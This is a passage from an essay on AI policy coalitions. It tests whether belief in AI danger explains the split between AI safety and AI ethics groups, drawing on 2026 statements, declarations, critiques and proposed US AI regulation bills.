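If disagreement about the danger is the main cause of the rift, we would expect groups to cooperate across it when they come to believe in the danger, or when a demand lets them leave the question open, and people who reject the danger to stay out. Two documents from 2026 fit this prediction fairly well.

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for its campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, published the statement *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* in 2026. The group's director, Evan Greer, dismissed the idea that AI executives should write the rules, but demanded regulation that would hold companies accountable for harm already done and prevent future harm. The group could demand this without giving up its old priorities or its distrust of the companies.

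*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) has a broader list of supporters. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI endorsed it alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on AI and human rights. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, in which more than 50 organisations work for AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair". A sceptic could still see the better-connected side setting the agenda again, so this broader support doesn't rule out the exclusion reading either.

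The researchers who objected to the pause letter in 2023 still do not support such alliances. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) mocked "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions", which stretch from Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. They think people who fear AI and people who promote it share a mistaken belief in its power.

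A harder test may come in Congress, where Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer proposals that would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models while leaving stronger state laws in place. Supporters of state rules on bias or surveillance can accept that combination. If a final deal gave up the state laws to get the regulator, the safety and ethics camps would have to choose between the two.
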